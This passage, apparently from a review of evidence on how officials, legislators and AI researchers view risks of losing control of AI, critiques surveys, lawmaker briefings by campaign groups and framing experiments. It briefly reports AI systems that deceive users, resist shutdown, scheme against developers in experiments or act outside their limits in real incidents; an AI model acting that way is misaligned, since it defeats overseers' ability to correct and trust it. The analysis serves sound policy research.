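The 61 per cent is therefore 34 of the 56 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. The foreword nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents", and according to a heading in the appendix, most experts placed the risk above their threshold. That heading is wrong even for the 56, because only 25 of them, less than half, did so.

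Depending on how the other 55 would have answered, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 31 per cent (if they all thought the risk was below their limit) to 80 per cent (if they all thought it was at or above their limit). Many of them probably had no number in mind, since 24 per cent of those asked for a limit said they were too uncertain to give one.

The answers of the nine people in the middle group are also hard to interpret. Someone who put both the risk and their limit below 1 per cent would count towards the 61 per cent, despite thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. More generally, the comparison does not separate people who think the risk is high from people who would accept very little risk. About a third of respondents set their limit below 1 per cent, so an estimate of 2 per cent would exceed it, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more.

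The figure also does not isolate fear of losing control, because the question covered catastrophes that AI might cause by any route. Respondents ranked misuse as the leading threat, so many may have been thinking of an engineered disease. At the launch, the lead author described the result as a judgement about humans losing control, which goes beyond what respondents had answered. The comparison does support a narrower claim, that many experienced practitioners think their country is taking more risk than it should.

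### What "outside human control" can have meant

The respondents' other answers show that most of them cannot have meant a disaster by "outside human control", so the 33 per cent median is less alarming than it may look.

While 87 per cent of respondents thought AI was at least 10 per cent likely to operate outside human control within ten years, only 26 per cent thought a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people was at least 10 per cent likely by 2050. The difference is 61 percentage points (the match with the headline figure is a coincidence). Anyone who thought loss of control meant such a catastrophe would have to consider the catastrophe at least as likely, because 2050 is more than ten years away. So if respondents were consistent, about six in ten must have had in mind a loss of control that could happen without mass death.

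The calculation is approximate because slightly different numbers of people may have answered each question. The answer format could also account for part of the difference. Respondents typed in a number for loss of control but picked from ranges for catastrophe, and a list with several small ranges may encourage people to choose one. Format alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The phrase could cover an AI agent that briefly escapes its restrictions, a government that has handed over so many decisions to AI that it no longer understands its own systems, or a permanent takeover. Several written answers described the gradual version, and one respondent worried about "what human skills atrophied" as people outsourced work to AI. Respondents may have had such different events in mind, which would help explain why their estimates clustered at the high and low ends. In the loosest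 sense, the event has already happened, because agents acted outside their limits in the incidents of July 2026, which came to light after the survey closed.

The 33 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with researchers' estimates of extinction risk, and it is not an estimate of loss of control in the strict sense defined at the outset. It does show that these practitioners took seriously the idea that AI systems could act without effective human control, which the officials of 2016 had mostly treated as a distant problem.

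### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials outside Washington have had less reason to study AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

Respondents became much more pessimistic about AI between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, 37 per cent thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive and 35 per cent thought it would be negative. In 2023, 22 per cent expected a positive effect and 55 per cent a negative one. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent over the same period, with increases from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, but the timing fits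 the release of ChatGPT better than any slow trend.

Majorities of local officials expected more surveillance (83 per cent), misinformation (69 per cent) and political polarisation (59 per cent), along with weaker data security and threats to democracy. Most of these harms come from misuse, so the officials' pessimism doesn't show that they had accepted arguments that AI could escape control or improve itself. Some 52 per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

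### What AI researchers say

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. Yet when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers to name their biggest worry about AI for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

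Both results can be true, because a researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction some day may still worry more about fake videos in the next election. AI Impacts measured how likely researchers thought an outcome was, while O'Donovan's team measured what came to mind first, so neither result can substitute for the other. People on each side of the debate still quote whichever result supports their view.

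Small changes in wording can also change the estimates considerably. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent when the question gave no cause for the extinction or disempowerment, and 10 per cent when other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so naming the cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Wording affected forecasts of timing even more. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that they could fully automate every occupation until 2116. An official told only one of these dates would be badly misled about what researchers expect.

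The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk is also an imperfect measure of concern about loss of control. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the written answers into about 50 categories and counted several worries close to loss of control separately from existential risk. "Alignment and control" received 4.0 per cent and "disempowerment" 1.0 per cent. Together with existential risk, that makes at most 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Splitting the answers into so many categories makes nearly every worry look rare, and even the largest category, malicious use, received only 10.6 per cent.

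Even so, the survey is strong evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with a runaway system. Their leading worries were malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, only 5 per cent gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of other researchers.

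To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements drawn from earlier interviews with AI experts, and their answers fell into two clusters.

People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other cluster consists of people who see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation, and want researchers to take precautions. In the whole sample of AI experts, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, the idea behind President Obama's joke about the power cord.

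The least concerned experts also tended to know the least about concepts such as instrumental convergence, the thesis about shared subgoals described earlier. About 63 per cent of the whole sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining such concepts would help, but he can't tell from his data whether knowledge causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship.

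Some 77 per cent of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought those risks overstated. A politician who hears that "most experts are concerned" should therefore ask whether the experts reject the view that the risks are overstated, or agree only that researchers should be concerned about them.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt.

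The team invited 182 researchers, selected partly for their interest in the subject, and 25 took part. It found seven of the 25 through literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, or personal recommendations. The team also deliberately sought some people who disagreed. This was a good way to find researchers with developed opinions but not to learn how common those opinions are, and Field and colleagues do not claim that researchers in general agree.

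The count of 20 may also be too high. Two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and a larger group, mostly academics, expressed minimal concern about the risks. If 20 is right, those two groups together include at most five people. The team also defined automated research broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, so a researcher could consider it urgent without expecting explosive growth. Sixteen interviews included doubts about such growth, and the most common constraint mentioned was limited computing power.

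The sharpest division was between researchers at AI companies and those at universities. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff may be better informed because they see the newest systems first, but they may also be more credulous, because people who already believe in self-improvement choose to work there and their employers need to impress investors. The interviews give reasons to suspect both, but they don't show which is right.

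### Do researchers worry more than officials?

The common claim is that researchers and officials hold different opinions. Ideally, a test of this claim would put the same question to a random sample of each group. The existing studies neither ask both groups the same question nor sample them randomly, as the table shows.

| Study | Who answered | Invited | Answered | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
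| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national-security practitioners | 350 | 111 | Median 33% that AI operates outside human control within ten years |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected US officials | – | 524, then 504 | 55% expected a negative overall effect in 2023 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | – | 2,778 | Roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers | 99,516 | 4,260 | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
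| Field | AI experts | 1,090 | 111 | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues | AI researchers, by interview | 182 | 25 | 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks |

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. Suppose that a fifth of all researchers are very worried about AI, and that worried people are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about it. If 30 per cent of the 20 worried researchers in every 100 reply, and 10 per cent of the other 80, there will be 6 worried replies and 8 others, so 43 per cent of respondents will be very worried. The three-to-one ratio is invented, but a 10 per cent response rate doesn't rule it out. Sceptics eager to counter hype could also bias a survey in the other direction.

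Some of the supposed difference disappears when one compares answers to similar questions. National-security practitioners ranked misuse first among threats, and so did researchers when asked for their main worry. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers in between. They placed national security and information among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that this matches the concerns of their own respondents.

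The officials look more alarmed than the researchers about timing. The national-security practitioners expected AGI-like systems by 2032, fifteen years before the earlier of the two AI Impacts dates. Much of this gap must come from the officials answering in 2026, after three more years of rapid progress. The surveys' definitions also differ. Still, this group's answers don't support the claim that officials think advanced AI is generations away.

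Local officials were far more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. In 2023, 55 per cent of local officials expected AI to have a negative overall effect, while only 9 per cent of the researchers O'Donovan surveyed in 2024 thought its risks outweighed its benefits. The questions were different, and the researchers came from 92 countries, but a 46-point gap is too large for wording alone to explain, and it is the reverse of the gap commonly claimed.

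AI researchers may well take extinction more seriously than officials do, but the survey figures cannot show by how much. Most national-security practitioners put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, whereas the median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent or more. However, the practitioners estimated extinction alone, within 50 years, and picked from ranges. The researchers' question also included permanent disempowerment, which a respondent could think much more likely than extinction, and most versions set no deadline.

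Officials' and researchers' views on recursive self-improvement can hardly be compared. The interviews cover what interested researchers think of it, but the surveys of officials cover only how fast they expect AI to advance, so the surveys don't show that officials reject the argument.

The best-supported difference is between people who work on AI risk and people who don't, and it appears among both officials and AI researchers. The safety researchers Field surveyed disagreed strongly that people can always turn AI off, while the academics were close to neutral. The national-security respondents, most of whom work on AI, complained that their colleagues were far behind. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. A scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues it was "ironic" that academics seemed less clued in than many of the public "or even politicians". The gap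 between a lab researcher and an average legislator is large, but much of it would also appear between that researcher and an average professor.

### Explanations for the gap

People who believe in a gap between researchers and officials usually explain it in one of four ways. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others, and some also apply to researchers.

Short time horizons may explain why some people ignore AI risk, but they don't distinguish officials from researchers very well. Officials may discount the risk because they plan for the next budget or election while the danger lies further off. Local officials fit this explanation, since most expected to make no decisions about AI in the next few years. One national-security practitioner said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." But the practitioners themselves expected AGI within about six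 years, which is inside many official planning periods. Among researchers, 42 per cent in Field's survey agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

Officials may also need stronger proof than researchers, because a minister who acts on a 5 per cent risk has to impose costs on companies and defend them in public, while a researcher can call the same risk serious without having to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem of acting before the evidence is clear the "evidence dilemma". The survey answers suggest that it would be hard to resolve. Practitioners were evenly split, at 39 per cent each, on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, and many said that no mechanism existed to turn a warning sign into a decision.

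Researchers have trouble supplying the kind of proof that officials could use. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less it captures the abstract danger behind it. A score on a coding test is easy to write into a rule, but a system might pass the test without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but no inspector could say exactly when it had begun. This part of the explanation is plausible, but the support for it is indirect. In 22 of the 25 interviews, researchers described milestones or evidence that would change their minds, such as a model that writes 10,000 lines of correct code. Asking officials the same question would show whether they ask for more evidence than that.

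Dependence on industry has the most direct support, because officials describe it themselves. Many of the practitioners said the government lacked the expertise to assess AI on its own terms and could not independently test companies' claims. They feared that companies would use this to shape policy for profit. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive made this fear of regulatory capture one of the main points of its coverage.

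Officials' dependence on companies for facts could make them either too relaxed or too worried. They may accept a company's assurances or its warnings, or distrust the company and dismiss both as marketing. This dependence better explains why officials find it hard to form a firm opinion than why they would be less worried than researchers. It could also get worse. Of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, where officials would see even less of them.

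The last explanation is that officials answer to voters, who care about prices and jobs and not about losing control of AI. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) tested part of this in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* by asking 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms from AI. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They also thought existential risks more likely, and a larger share of them wanted to slow AI development. Only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000 experts invited responded, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

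If voters are more worried than experts, accountability to them should make politicians more cautious about AI. The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, because people who tell pollsters a risk is serious may never vote on it. Support for regulation rose among local officials in 2023, perhaps because they were following a public that had just discovered ChatGPT, or perhaps because they had tried it and drawn their own conclusions. Most of the national-security practitioners were civil servants, military officers or appointees who had never needed votes.

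All four explanations assume that officials are not worried, but many of these practitioners were, and their case requires an explanation of why so little followed from their worry. When asked for the most significant gaps in the country's defence against AI threats, 59 per cent named slow response and 48 per cent named laws and regulations. Some wanted to race ahead and others wanted arms control, so even a government that shared their fears would not have learned from them what to do.

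## What legislators say in briefings and closed meetings

People who brief legislators in person learn more about their views than surveys show, because survey respondents rarely have to explain their answers. They can see what legislators already know, which part of the argument they resist, and whether they do anything afterwards. But most of these meetings are private, and nearly all the published accounts come from campaigners who requested the meetings.

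### Who gave the briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with British legislators. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) reports on 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only aides attended the other 14. About 42 per cent of the sample were members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35 per cent were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), covers roughly the first half of these meetings and discusses objections in more detail.

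Two campaigners have written about meetings with congressional offices. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published dialogue with hath, Akash Wasil describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June 2023. He was then working at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the lobbying group Center for AI Policy, wrote in a 2025 appeal for donations that its staff had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. At the time, the group had a month to find money or close.

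All three believed in the danger and wanted more people to do this kind of work. Green-Lowe's series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that the field has three researchers for every advocate and should reverse the ratio. Each therefore had a reason to report that meetings go well, so their accounts are most credible where they admit disappointment.

### What legislators knew

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. They also had few people to ask about it, because an MP typically has three to five aides, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff.

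Congressional aides similarly asked Wasil what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced systems. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe recalling a House member who did not know that people can't readily interpret how a language model works. Green-Lowe also surprised at least five congressional offices by telling them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. People outside these campaigns also describe a shortage of expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who sees "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right".

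British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. García Martínez explains this with the phrase "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns patterns from large amounts of data, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. She cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understood perhaps 3 per cent of how these networks work.

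The parliamentarians had believed that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, much the same belief that Wiener tried to correct in 1960. Someone who believes this will assume that if an AI system deceives people, someone programmed it to, and that the company can simply tell its engineers to stop. Learning otherwise makes it easier to accept that AI systems can pursue aims nobody intended. But none of the three accounts describes a legislator reasoning through whether people could regain control of such a system.

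These accounts contain even less about recursive self-improvement. Green-Lowe lists an "intelligence explosion" among the dangers that most worried his group, but he does not describe how aides responded to it. Wasil included loss of control and recursive self-improvement in a longer list of threats and rarely made them his main point, which he later regretted. His report that aides were open-minded about AI risk therefore mostly describes their reaction to a broader warning about global security.

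### Objections and answers

Wasil expected aides to laugh off extinction as science fiction, but few seem to have done so. Many said they could see how AI might threaten global security, and some said they were already worried about something like Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In Britain, García Martínez more often met people who had been unimpressed by AI when they used it, including an aide who told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

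She responded with examples of worrying behaviour, including a video of under two minutes about experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She says such examples help only partly, and jokes that watching a robot do a backflip persuades people more than any polished pitch. Some parliamentarians also assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. She explained that it only has to work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best one for its own goals.

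When discussing whether experts agree, García Martínez found that it mattered who seemed to be claiming that AI poses an extinction risk. If she said it herself, listeners would ask how, and she lacked the standing to convince them. So she handed them the 2023 statement and let them read the signatures. Some were surprised or uncomfortable to see the heads of AI companies on the list, which gave her a chance to explain what worried those executives. She could also quote a British minister who had said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

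Some parliamentarians replied that the company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern and answers it by pointing to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. That is a good reply to the charge of self-interest, but it doesn't establish that researchers in general agree, and the surveys described above show that they don't. A legislator persuaded mainly by famous names may change their mind after meeting an eminent sceptic.

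One parliamentarian was confident that if a company developed an unacceptably dangerous system, its board would stop it. García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they don't. Others were defeatist and asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they could not even remove videos of suicide from the internet. García Martínez agreed with the premise but argued that it was a reason to act before the technology is released.

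She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. A legislator who rejects the comparison has to argue that those rules are too strict or that AI is different. She says people usually understood the point, though the conversation could drift to bridges. AI does differ in that anyone drafting a law would have no agreed test of whether people could keep control of a future system, whereas engineers know how to check that a bridge can carry several times its expected load.

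Legislators also worried about losing the benefits of AI. Congressional aides asked Wasil how to regulate without stifling innovation, and several British parliamentarians said that technology companies often lobbied them about what AI could do for the country. ControlAI addresses this in its campaign statement by praising specialised AI for boosting science, medicine and growth, and objecting only to superintelligence. Legislators can therefore support the campaign without opposing AI in general.

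Congressional aides asked how the United States could regulate AI without losing to China. Green-Lowe gave his fullest answer to donors, and the first of its two parts does not depend on believing in runaway AI. His draft law would require large data centres to improve their security and check who their customers are. He thinks this would slow the flow of American technology to China enough to more than offset the time American companies would spend on safety audits.

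In the second part, Green-Lowe argues that racing ahead without safeguards would benefit the United States only if a recklessly built superintelligence shared its makers' values anyway and China was so close behind that America would lose its lead by spending three more weeks on testing. If each condition had a one-in-ten chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of both being true would be one in a hundred. Green-Lowe thinks it more likely that China would avoid building a misaligned superintelligence out of self-interest, in which case America should be careful too.

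This argument works better for audits, which take weeks, than for a long pause, which would give China much more time to catch up. It will also not persuade an aide who doubts that AI could escape control, because that aide has no reason to think a hastily built system would turn against its makers.

Political party made less difference to these conversations than García Martínez had expected. A background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology mattered more. Wasil couldn't identify any trait that predicted which aides would be sympathetic. Legislators who share a worry may still disagree about what to do. In April 2025 Green-Lowe's group rewrote its draft law to appeal to Republicans, so that it relied more on private auditors and less on government agencies.

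### "What can I do about it?"

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what a single legislator could do, complaining, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez says she has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation. Governor Ducey had raised much the same objection with Elon Musk in 2017.

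Many aides in Washington asked Wasil for a draft bill. He didn't have one, and later concluded that people would have taken him more seriously if he had brought one. Green-Lowe had a draft bill, and aides often asked him what other interest groups thought of it, because most offices only want to support a bill that has a good chance of passing.

Wasil found that aides often seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that somebody else was. He points out that few people change their own work because of a risk to humanity, and that aides with many priorities do not. About 10 per cent of the offices were considering introducing a bill on AI or playing a central part in someone else's. By the end he knew of about four aides, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation.

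These accounts seem to differ on how blunt a campaigner can be. When Green-Lowe talked about banning or pausing superintelligence research, he got "blank stares" and the meeting ended quickly, but when he proposed mandatory audits, he got respectful interest and invitations to return. ControlAI wants a prohibition and speaks openly about extinction, yet it has attracted many supporters in Britain.

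The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the British statement asks the government to keep its own promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, rather than asking for a prohibition. Both campaigns found that legislators will listen to an alarming account of the danger when the remedy sounds familiar. The settings also differed, as ControlAI mostly met politicians and asked for a signature, while Green-Lowe's group mostly met aides and wanted legislation. By 2026, British legislators had also seen more capable AI than was available when Green-Lowe wrote.

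ControlAI has since taken its call for a prohibition to Washington. It says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but this count is little evidence of how they responded. A commenter on the online essay *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* thinks it is still far from settled whether demanding an immediate international moratorium works better than asking for modest measures such as better safety tests.

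### What a signature is worth

Wasil and García Martínez both say that politicians and their aides are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so both look for actions instead, such as introductions to colleagues. ControlAI's main test is whether a parliamentarian signs its campaign statement.

The statement begins by citing a call from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When ControlAI first showed it to some MPs and aides, they all predicted that "nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

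These insiders misjudged what their colleagues would say in public. Politicians who privately take the danger seriously may keep quiet because they wrongly expect to be alone. But the result does not show that the word "extinction" attracted support, because ControlAI tested only one wording. A milder statement might have gained 200 names or gone unnoticed. Finding out would take an experiment that compared several wordings.

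Signing also doesn't commit a parliamentarian to the warning about extinction, which the statement attributes to other people. The statement itself claims only that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it mentions neither loss of control nor recursive self-improvement. A signature is therefore good evidence that a legislator will publicly associate themselves with the warning, the third degree of uptake, but weak evidence that they accept either argument.

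García Martínez says the first signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. She says support then grew steadily with each round of briefings, and faster after 40 to 50 people had signed, as signatories introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. In 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

Signatures did accelerate by her figures, but the faster pace does not seem to have lasted. By mid-May 2025, a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians she had briefed had signed, or about four a month. ControlAI seems to have passed 100 supporters in December, so it gained about eleven a month after May. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, or about five a month after December. Attention may have kept growing in other ways, since some supporters had moved on to raising superintelligence in debates, but the most willing legislators probably signed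 first.

The only detailed outside assessment of ControlAI's campaign appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They are not independent, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose all this and invite criticism.

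The comparison by lgonza and the co-author depends heavily on whom they count. ControlAI gained 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year, against 45 a year for Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law that they consider ControlAI's closest equivalent. But only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons, and both campaigns recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. Lgonza and the co-author point out that ControlAI was at a disadvantage because few voters or politicians had heard of superintelligence, while they already knew about climate change and Europe. ControlAI also began with no contacts in parliament and had only about three people working on the campaign.

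The assessment reports that 48.5 per cent of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in 2025. The briefings may have improved, AI itself may have become more alarming, or having colleagues on the list may have made signing easier. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a comparison group, because a parliament that heard nothing from ControlAI might also have become more worried over the same period.

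Even if that rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, it would explain only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so people must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. Only five to ten signatures are attributed to the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent. Many of the rest may have followed colleagues, which would fit García Martínez's account. If so, the list's growth does not show that more legislators had weighed the arguments.

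The rate also leaves out everyone who declined or ignored an invitation. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI and later wrote to others as well, but she doesn't say how many she contacted. If she had invited 500 and met 130, of whom half signed, the success rate would be 50 per cent of those she met but 13 per cent of those she invited. Those who didn't meet her were probably less interested on average, though some may have been busy.

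Even when someone replies, it can be hard to tell whether they are refusing. A reader who commented on *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* described receiving a response that made no commitments and might have been a template or written by a chatbot.

ControlAI can also point to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill, which one of ControlAI's supporters drafted with its help. These took politicians more effort than a signature, so they are better evidence that some legislators were willing to act. But they involved a small group and had not changed the law when the assessment appeared.

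### A roundtable in the House

In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee discussed AI with company executives and academics. An Associated Press reporter covered the discussion, so this account does not rely on a campaigner's memory. The coverage also shows which topics legislators raised when the subject was AI in general.

Most of the members raised other problems. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI's military use and energy consumption. John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action it considered immoral. That is a concern about control, but almost the opposite of the usual one, because the system would be too strict about ethics. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, compared one company's automated factories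 to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

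Crane's question shows that by 2026 a conservative member of Congress could raise human destruction on the record without apparent embarrassment. It doesn't show what he believed, or whether he meant a system escaping control or people misusing one. Many members were also worried by Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could get past conventional computer security, which could be dangerous if the model escaped control or if people misused it.

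Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped that AI would cure diseases and help the economy. But he said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place, and he feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

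## Experiments on framing and crisis exercises with officials

Researchers can test which messages work best with officials by randomly assigning who receives each message and comparing the groups. In crisis exercises, organizers put people in an invented emergency and record what they ask for. Officials have taken part in both, but the main experiment on legislators was not about loss of control, and researchers tested warnings of catastrophe on the public instead.

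### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories get legislators' attention as effectively as facts do. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only background on the think tank. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. Their later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

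Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. They conclude, rightly given such a small difference, that stories did as well as expert information. If 10 per cent of the offices that got the plain email had engaged (an invented figure), the rate would have been 12.8 per cent for expert information and 13.4 per cent for stories. With a third of the offices in each group, that is a difference of about 15 offices.

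The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see the last result as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

On the scale of uptake described earlier, a click shows only that someone was willing to hear more. An aide may have clicked out of curiosity without changing any belief. The plain email linked to the think tank's website, so part of the increase may have arisen only because a story or fact sheet is a more tempting link. Neither frame was about AI escaping control or improving itself, and legislators who will read about a wrongful arrest might still delete an email about extinction. The experiment also can't show whether the messenger matters,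 since every version came from the same think tank.

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment, on subjects other than AI, that tested whether briefings changed the positions of about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four, picked at random. He then compared about 300 cases in which he had briefed a legislator on a bill with 900 in which he had not. A group such as ControlAI could use a similar method by choosing at random which parliamentarians to invite first, then counting signatures in both groups before inviting the rest.

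Stories may also do worse on such a test than they did in the emails. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story that gets an email opened could therefore still reduce support for the policy it recommends.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms has lasted longer than the other reasons officials gave for dismissing the arguments. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

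This complaint includes the psychological claim that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in early 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. The headlines warned one group of existential risk, described immediate harms to another and praised AI's benefits to the third. A control group read none. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

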